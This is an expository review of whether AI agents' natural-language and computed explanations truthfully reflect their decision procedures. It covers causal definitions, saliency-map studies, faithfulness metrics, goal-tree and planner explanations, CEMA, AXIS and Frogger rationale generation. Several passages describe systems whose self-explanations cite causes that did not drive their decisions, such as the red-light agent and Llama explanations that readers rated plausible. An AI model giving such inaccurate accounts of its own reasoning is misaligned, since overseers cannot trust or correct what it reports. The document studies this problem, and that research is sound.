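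Holding other variables at their actual values matters when one cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so by the simple test her throw made no difference. But Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar choice of fixed facts makes Billy's throw a cause.

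Suppose a car's main emergency braking system brakes for a cyclist, and a backup system would have done so half a second later. If an engineer reruns the event with the cyclist hidden from only the main system, the car still stops because the backup brakes. To test whether the main system's detection of the cyclist caused the original stop, the engineer also has to keep the backup inactive, as it was in the original event.

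The definition also separates the two readings of the red-light sentence. Let L be the real light, P the red patch in the image, F the braking of the car in front, and S the agent's stop. P depends on L, F depends on L and on other things, and S = F. If the driver in front would have driven on without the red light, changing L changes F and therefore S, so the real light is an actual cause of the stop. Neither F nor S depends on P, so the patch is not a cause, whatever the engineer holds fixed.

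Halpern admits that he knows no way to show convincingly that any definition is the right one. The answers also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model of the forest fire records whether the match alone, the lightning alone, or both started the fire, the match and the lightning each become a full cause, even when either would have been enough. Two engineers who model the same car differently could therefore disagree about whether the pedestrian was a cause or only part of one.

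### Choosing one cause from many

People almost never give all the causes of an event. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how they choose which ones to give. One story in the review, a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash, involves over 20 events and 30 causes. Miller also quotes the philosopher Hanson, who says that a physician might attribute another road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the bend. Hanson says none of these explanations is truer than the others.

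The cause people cite depends partly on the alternative they have in mind. They usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and the best answer cites a difference between the two cases. They also favour causes that were abnormal. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the air, but the seals seem to explain it better because oxygen is present at every launch. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had similar reasons for supplementing his equations with assumptions about what normally happens, since the equations alone sometimes gave answers that most people would reject.

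In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read a story about a fatal crash and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They more often imagined the victim, Mr Jones, taking his usual route home when he had taken an unusual one, and leaving work on time when he had left early. When asked to take the side of the other driver's family, they instead imagined that driver acting differently. The causes were much the same in each case, but what people picked out depended on what was unusual and whose side they were on.

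Choosing a few causes from many is a kind of abstraction, so it doesn't by itself make an explanation false. The sentence about the red light misdescribes the agent's processing because the red patch isn't one of the causes.

An explanation can also name a real cause that doesn't answer the question asked. Suppose a car stops at a red light, ten metres short of the line, and a passenger asks why it stopped there rather than at the line. The reason is the car in front. Citing the red light wouldn't answer the passenger's question, although the light did make the car stop.

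People also tend to cite causes they can see. When asked why they find spiders scary, they are more likely to mention the legs than their parents' fear of spiders, even though people with a spider phobia are more likely to have relatives who share it. A red light is easy to see and a good reason to stop, so an onlooker may well cite it, rather than the car in front, as the reason a vehicle stopped. An annotator labelling road users as causally active or not may do the same.

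Miller assumes that an agent explaining its own decision doesn't have to infer the causes, because it is certain of them. That can hold when the component that writes the explanation reads the decision procedure. It fails for the invented driving agent, because the component that writes its explanations receives the same image but has no access to the braking rule.

Computers can make the selection too, but a statistical method inherits the problem of correlation. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, look for the combination of facts x that best accounts for evidence e without irrelevant detail. They score each candidate by the generalized Bayes factor,

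P(e | x) / P(e | not x).

For the agent's stops, the red light scores 0.9 / (40/600) = 13.5, which would make it an excellent explanation if the only other candidates were pedestrians and road signs. Braking by the car in front would score higher, since the agent never stops without it, but only if someone had listed it as a candidate. Yuan and colleagues intend their method for non-causal questions as well, and acknowledge that statistical relevance doesn't fully capture causal relations.

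We can also rank features already known to be causes. Miller describes a measure of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause makes the difference by itself. If a car would have braked for either the light or the pedestrian, each gets 1/2. In an election won by 17 votes to 2, seven other voters would have to switch before one vote for the winner could decide the result, so each winning vote gets 1/8. A network that adds up many weak signals may resemble the election. If so, a text that names one signal correctly identifies only a very small part of the cause.

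### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Researchers encountered the difference between salience and cause when they tried to explain agents that learned Atari games by trial and error. They often used saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that most influence the network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small area, record how much the output changes, and repeat this across the screen.

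*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) applied saliency maps to a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the agent prepared its winning shot, the map highlighted little besides its own paddle. The paper's explanation was that the ball and the opponent moved predictably and so needed little attention. After the shot, the map centred on the ball, and the paper's explanation was that neither paddle could now change the outcome. Both explanations are plausible, but there would probably have been an equally plausible one if the map had highlighted something else.

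Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how common this kind of reasoning was. Of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps to support claims about agents, making 46 claims in all. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some seemed impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

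Saliency maps rely on interventions such as blurring part of the screen. But blurring changes only the picture, not the state of the game, and may produce an image that never appeared in the network's training. Atrey and colleagues instead used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers change the state of the game and redraws the screen to match. They used three kinds of saliency map to test three hypotheses about agents playing two games.

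In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall of bricks, and people had concluded that agents learn to aim at it. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting grew weaker in one direction and stronger in the other, and the original pattern didn't return when they also moved the ball and paddle. The highlighting seems to have depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

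The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the map highlighted the displayed score nearly as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned different rewards in each case, often because it died early, but the highlighting of the score followed almost the same pattern. Changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in highlighting (coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27). The score apparently did affect how the agent played, so it was correctly highlighted, but the map did not show how the agent used it.

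The last hypothesis came from watching the maps, where enemies near the player seemed to be highlighted more strongly. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed at most a weak relationship between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on the highlighting. The pattern seems to have come largely from how observers read the maps.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for establishing explanations. In the Breakout and enemy tests, however, they measured how the maps changed, not what the agent did. The Amidar agent might have avoided nearby enemies without the map showing it. The results therefore weaken the maps as evidence, but they don't establish whether people's explanations of the agents' behavior were false.

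*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports a later experiment that tested behaviour directly in Pong. A trained agent that easily beat its opponent in the normal game couldn't return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent's paddle. It seems to have relied on that paddle, as the invented driving agent relies on the car in front. This reliance is easy to miss in the paper's maps of trained agents, which show the ball and both paddles as important, because the natural interpretation is that the agent tries to send the ball past its opponent. But hiding the paddle also produces a screen unlike any in training, so a cleaner test would leave it visible and make it move independently of the ball.

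Researchers have since tried to make saliency maps more rigorous. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) aimed to compare how faithfully different maps reflect the agents, and said nobody had done this computationally before. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes past use of the maps as mainly exploratory, and proposes a more systematic way to study patterns of attention. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most experiments with saliency maps used Atari games, and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis.

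### Matching the features behind the decision and the words

*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) proposes applying feature importance to texts. It defines faithfulness as the alignment between the features that drive a model's decision and the features its explanation emphasizes. For the red-light agent, the brake lights would rank highest for the decision and the red light would rank highest for the text, so the measure would correctly show poor alignment.

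Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, tested the idea on language models answering multiple-choice questions. They first estimated how much each word of the question contributed to the model's answer, and then how much it contributed to the explanation the model wrote afterwards. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1)),

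where m is the number of words ranked and dᵢ is the difference between word i's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The model wrote five explanations for each question. On a set of common-sense questions, explanations from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an average match score of 0.18 when the researchers estimated importance with LIME, which removes words at random and fits a simple model to the results. The worst of the five explanations averaged 0.05 and the best averaged 0.32. The scores were almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Training the model to prefer its better-matched explanations raised the average by 13%. Three annotators rated a sample of explanations from the trained and untrained models 2.88 and 2.92 out of 3 for plausibility, so the poor matches weren't visible to readers.

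The scores depended heavily on the method. A second method, which uses the model's gradients, gave an average of 0.42 for the same model and questions. Admoni and colleagues report that the two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time and overlapped by about 60% in their top three. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often, although the researchers call this moderate agreement. Training on one method's scores also did little to improve the other's. Until researchers know which method identifies the words that drive an answer, a high score is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

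Even perfect estimates of importance wouldn't establish that the explanation is true, because the measure depends on which parts of the input prompted the text, not on what the text claims. If the driving agent wrote "I am ignoring the brake lights ahead" whenever it saw them, the brake lights would rank first for both the decision and the text, but the explanation would be false. Comparing the rankings could still help find suspicious explanations for an engineer to test.

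*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses an intervention instead. A language model edits its input to try to change its own answer, and the researchers check whether the answer changes. They also check how small the edit is, since a complete rewrite would reveal little about which part mattered. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87. The red-light agent would fail this test if its text component proposed turning the light in the image green, because the brake lights ahead would still make it stop.

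## Explanations computed from the agent's own decision procedure

The hypothetical red-light agent gave wrong reasons because the component that wrote them had no access to the braking rule. Developers can avoid this by computing each explanation from the procedure that selected the action. The explanation then depends on the decision by design, although errors can still come from the procedure's inputs, a simplified model of the procedure, or the wording.

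### Reading a reason off a goal tree

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store what they take to be facts as beliefs, the goals they pursue as desires, and the plans they have adopted as intentions. Programmers write the plans in advance and specify the conditions that must hold before the agent can use them. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes such a program as a goal-plan tree. Each goal branches into either steps the agent must carry out or options from which it picks one, and the branches end in actions. Winikoff and colleagues had earlier defined a way to use such trees to answer "Why did you do X?"

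In their example, an agent wants coffee. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Better free coffee is available in Ann's office if she is in, and a shop sells good coffee for money. The agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. At the time, a colleague's card was available, the agent had money and Ann was out. If someone asks why it took its own card, the method collects six factors of three types:

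- **Desires** are the goals above the action in the tree. Here the agent wanted kitchen coffee. The method omits the broader goal of getting coffee because it is less informative.
- **Beliefs** are conditions that made the action possible or ruled out other options. The agent had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office.
- **Valuings** are preferences for the chosen option over others that were available. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

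The goals and conditions in this answer come from the program, so they are true of it as long as the tree and the record of the run match the code. But not every condition necessarily affected the choice. Some agents try their options in a fixed order and take the first one whose condition holds. Winikoff's method cites only the failed conditions of earlier options for these agents, and each of those affected the choice, since the agent would otherwise have stopped at that option. The coffee agent, however, can pick any available option. The method still cites Ann's absence, even though an agent that preferred the kitchen would have gone there with Ann in her office. An engineer can find out whether her absence mattered by rerunning the program with Ann in her office.

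The valuings are less reliable. The basic method infers them from the agent's choice. If the agent could have gone to the shop but went to the kitchen, the method assumes it preferred the kitchen. But if the program had picked at random, "I preferred kitchen coffee" would report a preference that isn't in the code. Winikoff notes that programmers can annotate the tree with how each option affects what the agent values, which allows a more precise explanation. That explanation would be true only if the program used those values when it chose.

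The agent's beliefs can also be wrong about the world, as when dirt on the lens set off the car's pedestrian detector. If a neural network processes the camera feed from Ann's office and fails to detect her behind a monitor, the tree can't explain the mistake because it contains only the network's output.

Winikoff uses these concepts because people use them to explain why they chose a course of action. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, likewise cite de Graaf and Malle (2017) to support modelling machine explanations on human ones. This is a good argument about what listeners will find natural, but it supports the truth of an explanation only when the agent has something for the words to refer to. A BDI program does, because it stores its goals and beliefs as separate entries. A neural network may have nothing that corresponds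 to "I wanted", even though an explanation using those words would sound just as natural.

### Why this action instead of that one

Winikoff's 2026 paper extends the method to questions that name an alternative, of the form "Why did you do X instead of F?" The extended method drops the goals that X and F share and the conditions of earlier actions, and keeps the factors that bear on the choice between them. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer shrinks from six factors to two, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. If the person names no alternative, the method finds the ones the tree allows and combines the answers. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed about the same once the full answer had more than ten factors.

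Winikoff then compared full, contrastive and no explanations in an online experiment. He kept 104 of the 161 respondents, excluding those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Software generated the explanations from a goal tree, but Winikoff put them into English by hand.

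People trusted the systems significantly more when they received contrastive explanations than when they received full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones for the pancake robot, and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail. The contrastive group was more confident that the system had acted correctly in two of the six scenarios, and reported better understanding in one. The result for understanding is weak evidence, because six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive.

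When all participants later saw both versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no significant preference in the others. Winikoff suggests that some contrastive answers addressed an alternative nobody had considered. One explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip.

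Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff speculates that the explanations were too long or complex. The experiment didn't include false explanations, so it didn't test whether readers would notice them.

### Describing a learned policy

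A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns its policy by trial and error, and the result may be a neural network with no readable goals or conditions. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) developed algorithms that let a robot describe its policy and answer general and specific questions about it. They applied the algorithms to hand-written rules, policies learned as tables, and deep networks. One aim was to help non-experts diagnose faults.

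A summary can fit most of what a robot does and still be wrong about the cause, as the red-light agent's sentence was. Summaries also lose detail. According to *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025), some methods simplify the decision problem and explain the simplified version exactly, while others simplify the finished policy. Either way, the explanation may not hold for the original agent.

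Madumal and colleagues instead model the effects of the agent's actions. They work with model-free agents, which learn which actions bring reward without learning how their environment works. A person first draws a graph showing which quantities affect which others under each action. A program then fits equations for these effects to the agent's recorded experience.

The main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game, with four actions and nine variables. A user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and under the fitted model barracks would be the better choice if it had three. The program identifies this difference and follows the graph from depots to the variables that produce reward, which are destroyed enemy units and buildings. It then uses a template to explain that the agent built a depot to have more depots, because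 its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

This approach is weak because the graph describes the game rather than the agent's policy. An agent that had simply learned to build a depot in the second minute would get the same explanation. An engineer could test the explanation by changing the number of depots from one to three and checking whether the agent switches to barracks. Madumal and colleagues check less directly, by predicting that the agent will take the action whose equation forecasts the largest change and counting how often it does. The fitted equations may also be wrong in situations where the agent has little experience, including those covered by "why not" questions.

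The explanations were tested on 120 people who watched agents play. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that participants predicted the agent's actions significantly better with these explanations than with the alternatives and found them more satisfying, but didn't trust the agent significantly more. Better prediction is some evidence that an explanation is right, but a wrong reason can also predict behaviour well.

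### Causes inside a planner

It is possible to model the calculation that produced the decision instead. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, do this for Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe choices with uncertain results. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The planner works out the value V of each state from

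V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′)[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over possible next states and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, determines how much later rewards count. The planner then chooses the action with the highest expected value.

Both papers begin with a car that has stopped behind a truck. The passenger can't tell whether it is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass, or broken. Suppose the planner gives waiting a value of −8, a safe pass −2 and a collision −500, and estimates a 2% chance of a collision if the car passes. The expected value of passing is

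0.98 × (−2) + 0.02 × (−500) = −11.96,

so the car waits. If an engineer lowers the collision estimate to 1%, passing is worth −6.98 and the car passes. It also passes if she leaves the estimate alone and changes the value of waiting to −15. The estimated risk and the low cost of waiting are therefore both causes, and either would be a true answer to the passenger.

The framework can find both because it treats the quantities in the planner's equations as variables in a causal model. A second model represents how features of the current situation, such as the truck's position, affect the chosen action under a fixed policy. The program tests variables against a version of the definition of actual cause and inserts the ones it selects into a sentence template.

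Nashed and colleagues (2022) prove that when a planner looks a limited number of steps ahead, their graph preserves the cause-and-effect relationships in the reasoning that selects the action. This guarantee covers only the planner's reasoning. For example, the planner's 2% estimate of the chance of a collision explains why the car waited, even if the actual chance was 0.1%.

The guarantee also holds only when the analysis is exact. For larger problems and neural networks, the 2025 paper offers approximate methods, which can miss causes or misjudge their importance. Designers also decide which variables can count as causes. Nashed and colleagues treat the discount factor γ as fixed background because they think users are unlikely to want it as an answer. So if a planner made a bad choice because it gave too little weight to the future, the explanation would cite something else.

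Nashed and colleagues divide explanation into working out what the user is asking, finding the causes, selecting some of them and presenting the result. Their paper is mostly about finding the causes. They assume that the question is already clear, and do not claim that their templates are better than other wordings.

### Simulating alternatives: a CEMA explanation

In traffic, a causal graph would have to cover many vehicles that keep reacting to each other. CEMA, the system Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) present in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead needs only a model that can simulate how a scene might continue. They use it to explain an existing driving planner, which predicts where other vehicles are going and searches for a good route.

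In one of their scenarios, another car, vehicle 1, cuts in front of the automated car and begins to slow down. The passenger sees on a display that the automated car plans to move left and asks, "Why will you change lanes?" CEMA answers in several steps:

1. The researchers code the question by hand as a "why" question about a future lane change.
2. The program rewinds the scene to just before the lane change and simulates 100 continuations. In each one it draws destinations and paths for the other vehicles from the planner's predictions, and records whether the automated car changes lanes.
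3. To find the purpose of the lane change, it compares the average results of continuations with and without it, including travel time, acceleration and collisions. Travel time differs most.
4. To find what prompted the lane change, it rewinds further, to the start of the car's previous action, and simulates again. It describes each continuation with yes-or-no features, such as whether vehicle 1 decelerates or is slower than the automated car.
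5. It fits a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts from these features whether the car changes lanes. The features with the largest weights rank highest as causes.
6. A rule-based program called SimpleNLG turns the result into English: "It will decrease the time to goal."

When the passenger asks why changing lanes is quicker, CEMA answers, "Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us." When asked why vehicle 1 will be slower, it replies that the vehicle will decelerate and turn right.

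CEMA ranks causes by how strongly they correlate with the decision, following a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas about how people choose causes. These correlations are better evidence than correlations in driving logs, because every simulation starts from the same past and the program varies what the other vehicles do. But they can still mislead, because one set of features describes the period during and after the lane change. If the automated car stays behind vehicle 1, it has to slow to a similar speed, but if it moves left, it can keep going. So vehicle 1 may be "slower than us" partly because the automated car changed lanes. This is less of a problem for vehicle 1's deceleration, which doesn't depend on the automated car's speed.

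The calculation of purposes has a similar problem. CEMA subtracts the average result without the lane change from the average result with it, as in a randomized trial, but it doesn't randomize the lane change. Suppose vehicle 1 slows down in half the simulations. In those, the car always changes lanes and arrives after 14 seconds, when staying behind would have taken 20. In the other half, it stays in its lane and arrives after 12. The comparison gives 14 − 12 = 2, so changing lanes appears to add two seconds when it actually saves six. The ranking in the lane-change scenario was sensible, but running each simulation twice, once with the lane change and once without, would be more reliable.

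Gyevnar and colleagues report that CEMA's causes agreed with expert explanations in all four scenarios they tested. CEMA still found the main causes when they expanded the lane-change scene to 20 vehicles, which produced 180 features. The rankings also changed little with fewer simulations or less accurate predictions. This is good evidence that the results are stable, but it doesn't rule out a bias in the comparison. In a separate survey, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the best-rated explanations written by other participants.

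CEMA can also give wrong explanations when the simulator differs from the world. The simulated car is given the exact positions of the other vehicles. If a real car braked because of dirt on its lens, CEMA couldn't select the dirt as the cause, because the dirt isn't one of its features. It might instead name a feature it does have, such as the movement of a nearby vehicle.

The wording can also hide uncertainty. In another scenario, the passenger asks whether failing to give way could have caused a collision, and CEMA replies, "A collision would not have occurred." But if the chance of a collision were 1%, CEMA's 100 simulations would still show no collisions about 37% of the time. The reply "I found no collision in 100 simulations" would be less reassuring but easier to defend.

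### A language model that questions a simulator

Gyevnár and colleagues avoided neural text generators partly because such generators can invent things. They tried ChatGPT for comparison and found its explanations inconsistent and only sometimes correct. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system, AXIS, in which a language model has access to a simulator and writes the explanation.

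The language model receives the user's question and a description of the scene. It can have the simulator add or remove a vehicle, change what a vehicle does, or report what a vehicle was doing at a certain time. After each result it writes a provisional explanation and chooses another query, for up to ten rounds. In two tests that DeepSeek-R1 reported for the lane-change scene, the automated car stayed in its lane both when vehicle 1 didn't make its manoeuvre and when vehicle 1 was absent. Unlike CEMA's regression, these tests change a suspected cause directly.

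The researchers tested AXIS with five language models from 2024 and 2025 on ten driving scenarios. Another model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's explanation. Claude 3.5 also used each explanation to predict a vehicle's goal and its next action, choosing from four options each time. The table compares each model's results with and without AXIS.

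| Language model | Correctness (1–5) | Goals predicted correctly | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without an explanation, Claude correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions. AXIS raised the correctness score for all five models and improved goal prediction for four, but next-action prediction got worse for three.

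These gains probably overstate AXIS's advantage. For each question, the researchers used the round whose explanation scored best on correctness and preference. The language models working alone got only one attempt, so AXIS would have had an advantage even if its rounds differed only by chance. The samples were also small. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, in which case a rise from 59% to 73% means three more correct answers. Claude scored correctness by comparing the explanations with an expert's account, without running new simulations, so the scores measure agreement with the expert.

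Errors can also enter between the simulations and the text. In later rounds, Llama sometimes removed a vehicle it hadn't tested before and based its whole explanation on that result, ignoring earlier results. Even if every simulation result is correct, nothing in AXIS forces the final text to agree with them. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the automated car had changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid vehicle 1. Its two tests are good evidence that the car wouldn't have changed lanes without vehicle 1, but supporting "exclusively" also requires tests that keep vehicle 1 and remove the other vehicles.

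## Explanations learned from what people say

A program can generate reasons from a goal tree or a planner, but many learned agents contain nothing so readable, so some researchers trained a second network to imitate the reasons people give for similar actions. Páez was referring to this method when he wrote that agents' explanations may be rationalizations, a word he took from the method's developers. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) define "AI rationalization" as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They contrast it with explanation, which implies an accurate account of the decision process, and say that their texts need not represent that process. In return, they hoped for texts that non-experts find natural and that appear fast enough for people working alongside a robot.

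### A network trained on players' remarks

In the arcade game Frogger, the player moves a frog up the screen, first between cars on a road and then across a river on floating logs. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud and then matched their recorded remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs. Ehsan and colleagues wanted a definite right answer for every situation, so they used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar remarks. The grammar assigned a sentence to every possible combination

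(s₁, a, s₂),

where s₁ is the frog's position and the layout of the board before the move, a is the move, and s₂ is the position and layout afterwards. They then trained an encoder-decoder network, a type common in machine translation at the time, to turn each combination into its sentence. One half of such a network condenses the input into numbers, and the other half produces words from those numbers.

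The researchers tested the network on combinations they had kept out of training and checked whether each sentence it produced matched the right grammar rule. It did so 78%, 69% and 80% of the time on boards with 25%, 50% and 75% obstacles. Always choosing the most common rule would have been right 17% to 20% of the time, so the network had clearly learned which remark goes with which situation.

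But it had learned nothing about why the agent moved. Ehsan and colleagues describe its input as the agent's internal representation of states and actions, which here means the board and the move in the agent's own format. An agent trained by Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, also stores an estimate of future reward for each available move, and normally picks the move with the highest estimate. The translation network never receives those estimates. Its training rewards it only for producing the sentence that goes with a given board and move. If r is whatever made the agent choose its move, and y is the text, then

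P(y | s₁, a, s₂, r) = P(y | s₁, a, s₂).

Suppose one agent moves right because a car is coming from the left, and another moves right on every fifth turn, regardless of traffic. If both make the same move on the same board, the network is equally likely to write "I moved right to avoid the car" for either, although this is true only of the first.

The network also receives the board as it looked after the move, so its explanation can include a gap in the traffic that opened only after the frog moved. The agent may not have been able to predict that gap.

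Many of the sentences may still be true. An agent that has lost many games by being hit by cars probably does step aside because of the cars, as a person would. The more an agent's play resembles human play, the more often human reasons will fit it. However, Ehsan and colleagues consider Frogger a notable test partly because reinforcement learning agents don't learn to play it the way people do, which is a reason to expect a poor fit.

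### What people thought of the reasons

Ehsan and colleagues asked 53 adults to imagine being confined to a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch food across a version of the Frogger board. Three robots made identical moves. One gave reasons written by the network, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed utility values, numbers rating its options. Participants watched three videos in which the robots succeeded and three in which they failed, then ranked the robots by how satisfying their statements were. The robot that gave reasons received the most first places, the one that announced its moves the most second places, and the one that displayed numbers the most third places. All three differences were statistically significant.

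Participants ranked last the robot that displayed numerical values. If those values determined its moves, it was the only robot whose output came from its decision procedure. The low ranking is understandable, since bare numbers mean little to most people. But one participant said the reasons made it possible to "get into" the robot's mind, although those reasons used nothing from the decision procedure except the move.

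Two years later, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a network directly on players' remarks, without a grammar. The game paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on the player's microphone, and sixty people supplied more than 2,000 remarks. The researchers renamed the method "rationale generation", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses. They still said that rationales don't literally expose a system's inner workings.

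They built two versions of the network. The focused-view version received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, because a Q-learning agent can learn to play well from such a limited window. The complete-view version received the whole board. Both also received the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives.

In the first of two studies, 128 people watched five videos of single moves. Half rated the focused-view texts and half rated the complete-view texts. Each video came with three rationales: one from the network, a random remark from the players, and the player's remark that three researchers considered best. Participants rated each from 1 to 5 on whether it gave them confidence in the character, seemed human, justified the move, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. Both networks beat the random remarks on all four questions but did worse than the best human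 remarks. The researchers acknowledge that random remarks are a low baseline, so beating them shows only that the texts aren't nonsense.

In the other study, 65 people compared the two versions directly, and most preferred the complete view. It gave more of them confidence in the agent (48 to 15), and more wanted that style from a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). But an agent that sees only a 7 × 7 window can't respond to a log outside it, and the complete-view network's explanations can mention that log. For such an agent, people preferred the version more likely to cite things that couldn't have influenced the move.

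Human players, not an autonomous agent, chose the moves in these videos, and the researchers fed those moves to the networks. Participants who said that a rationale helped them understand the agent were therefore judging an explanation of another person's move. Their comments suggest that they checked whether the text matched the board, and one described asking whether they would have given the same reasons. These are good ways to judge plausibility. Another participant wanted detailed reasons after a failure so that they could fix the robot's reasoning, and a plausible text could be worse than no text for that purpose.

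### The other works Páez cites

The Frogger network fits Páez's description of natural-language explanations fairly well, but he first cites two other works as examples of the method, and neither describes an agent that explains its own decisions.

McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *Hidden Factors and Hidden Topics*, present a recommender system that learns from product ratings and the reviews that accompany them. It predicts the rating that user u will give product i as

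α + βᵤ + βᵢ + γᵤ · γᵢ.

Here α is a constant, and the two β terms adjust for the user and the product. The list γᵢ describes the product's hidden properties, and γᵤ describes how much the user likes each of them. The same γᵢ also determines how much of the product's reviews concerns each topic k:

θᵢₖ = exp(κγᵢₖ) / Σⱼ exp(κγᵢⱼ),

where a larger κ concentrates the reviews on fewer topics. For example, a property of books might go with a topic full of words about wizards. If a novel has a high value for that property, the model expects its reviews to mention wizards, and it expects readers who like wizards to rate the novel highly.

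This ties words to predictions more closely than the Frogger network does, because changing γᵢ can change both. But adding the same number to all of a product's properties leaves the topics unchanged and usually changes the predicted rating. A prominent topic can also raise or lower the rating, depending on whether the user likes it, and the topic words don't show which. The system's words are labels for patterns in users' ratings. McAuley and Leskovec want to justify those ratings and don't claim to explain an autonomous agent's choices.

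In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), the explanations come from people, who tell a software agent how to play Mario Bros. with sentences such as "Jump on enemies." A program separates advice from warnings with about 85% accuracy by classifying each sentence as positive or negative. The agent follows each piece of advice a set number of times, for example the first 25 times it meets an object in a particular position, and then relies on what it has learned from the results.

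Here a person's words cause some of the agent's actions, but the words are instructions, not explanations, so someone would have to write a separate sentence to explain a jump to an onlooker. "It jumped because a player told it to" would probably be true of the fifth jump, but it might be false by the hundredth, when the agent could be jumping because jumping had earned it rewards.

Of these three works, only the Frogger paper describes the kind of text Páez is writing about, and its network was never meant to report the agent's reasons. The paper illustrates a method that doesn't guarantee true explanations, but it is poor evidence about natural-language explanations in general, because some of them come from the agent's own plan.

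### Tying the text to a driving network's attention

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to connect human-sounding explanations to the network that makes the decision. They first collected BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), a dataset of 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, about 77 hours in all. Annotators imagined they were driving instructors and wrote what the driver was doing and why, for example that the car was changing lanes "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". They annotated more than 26,000 actions.

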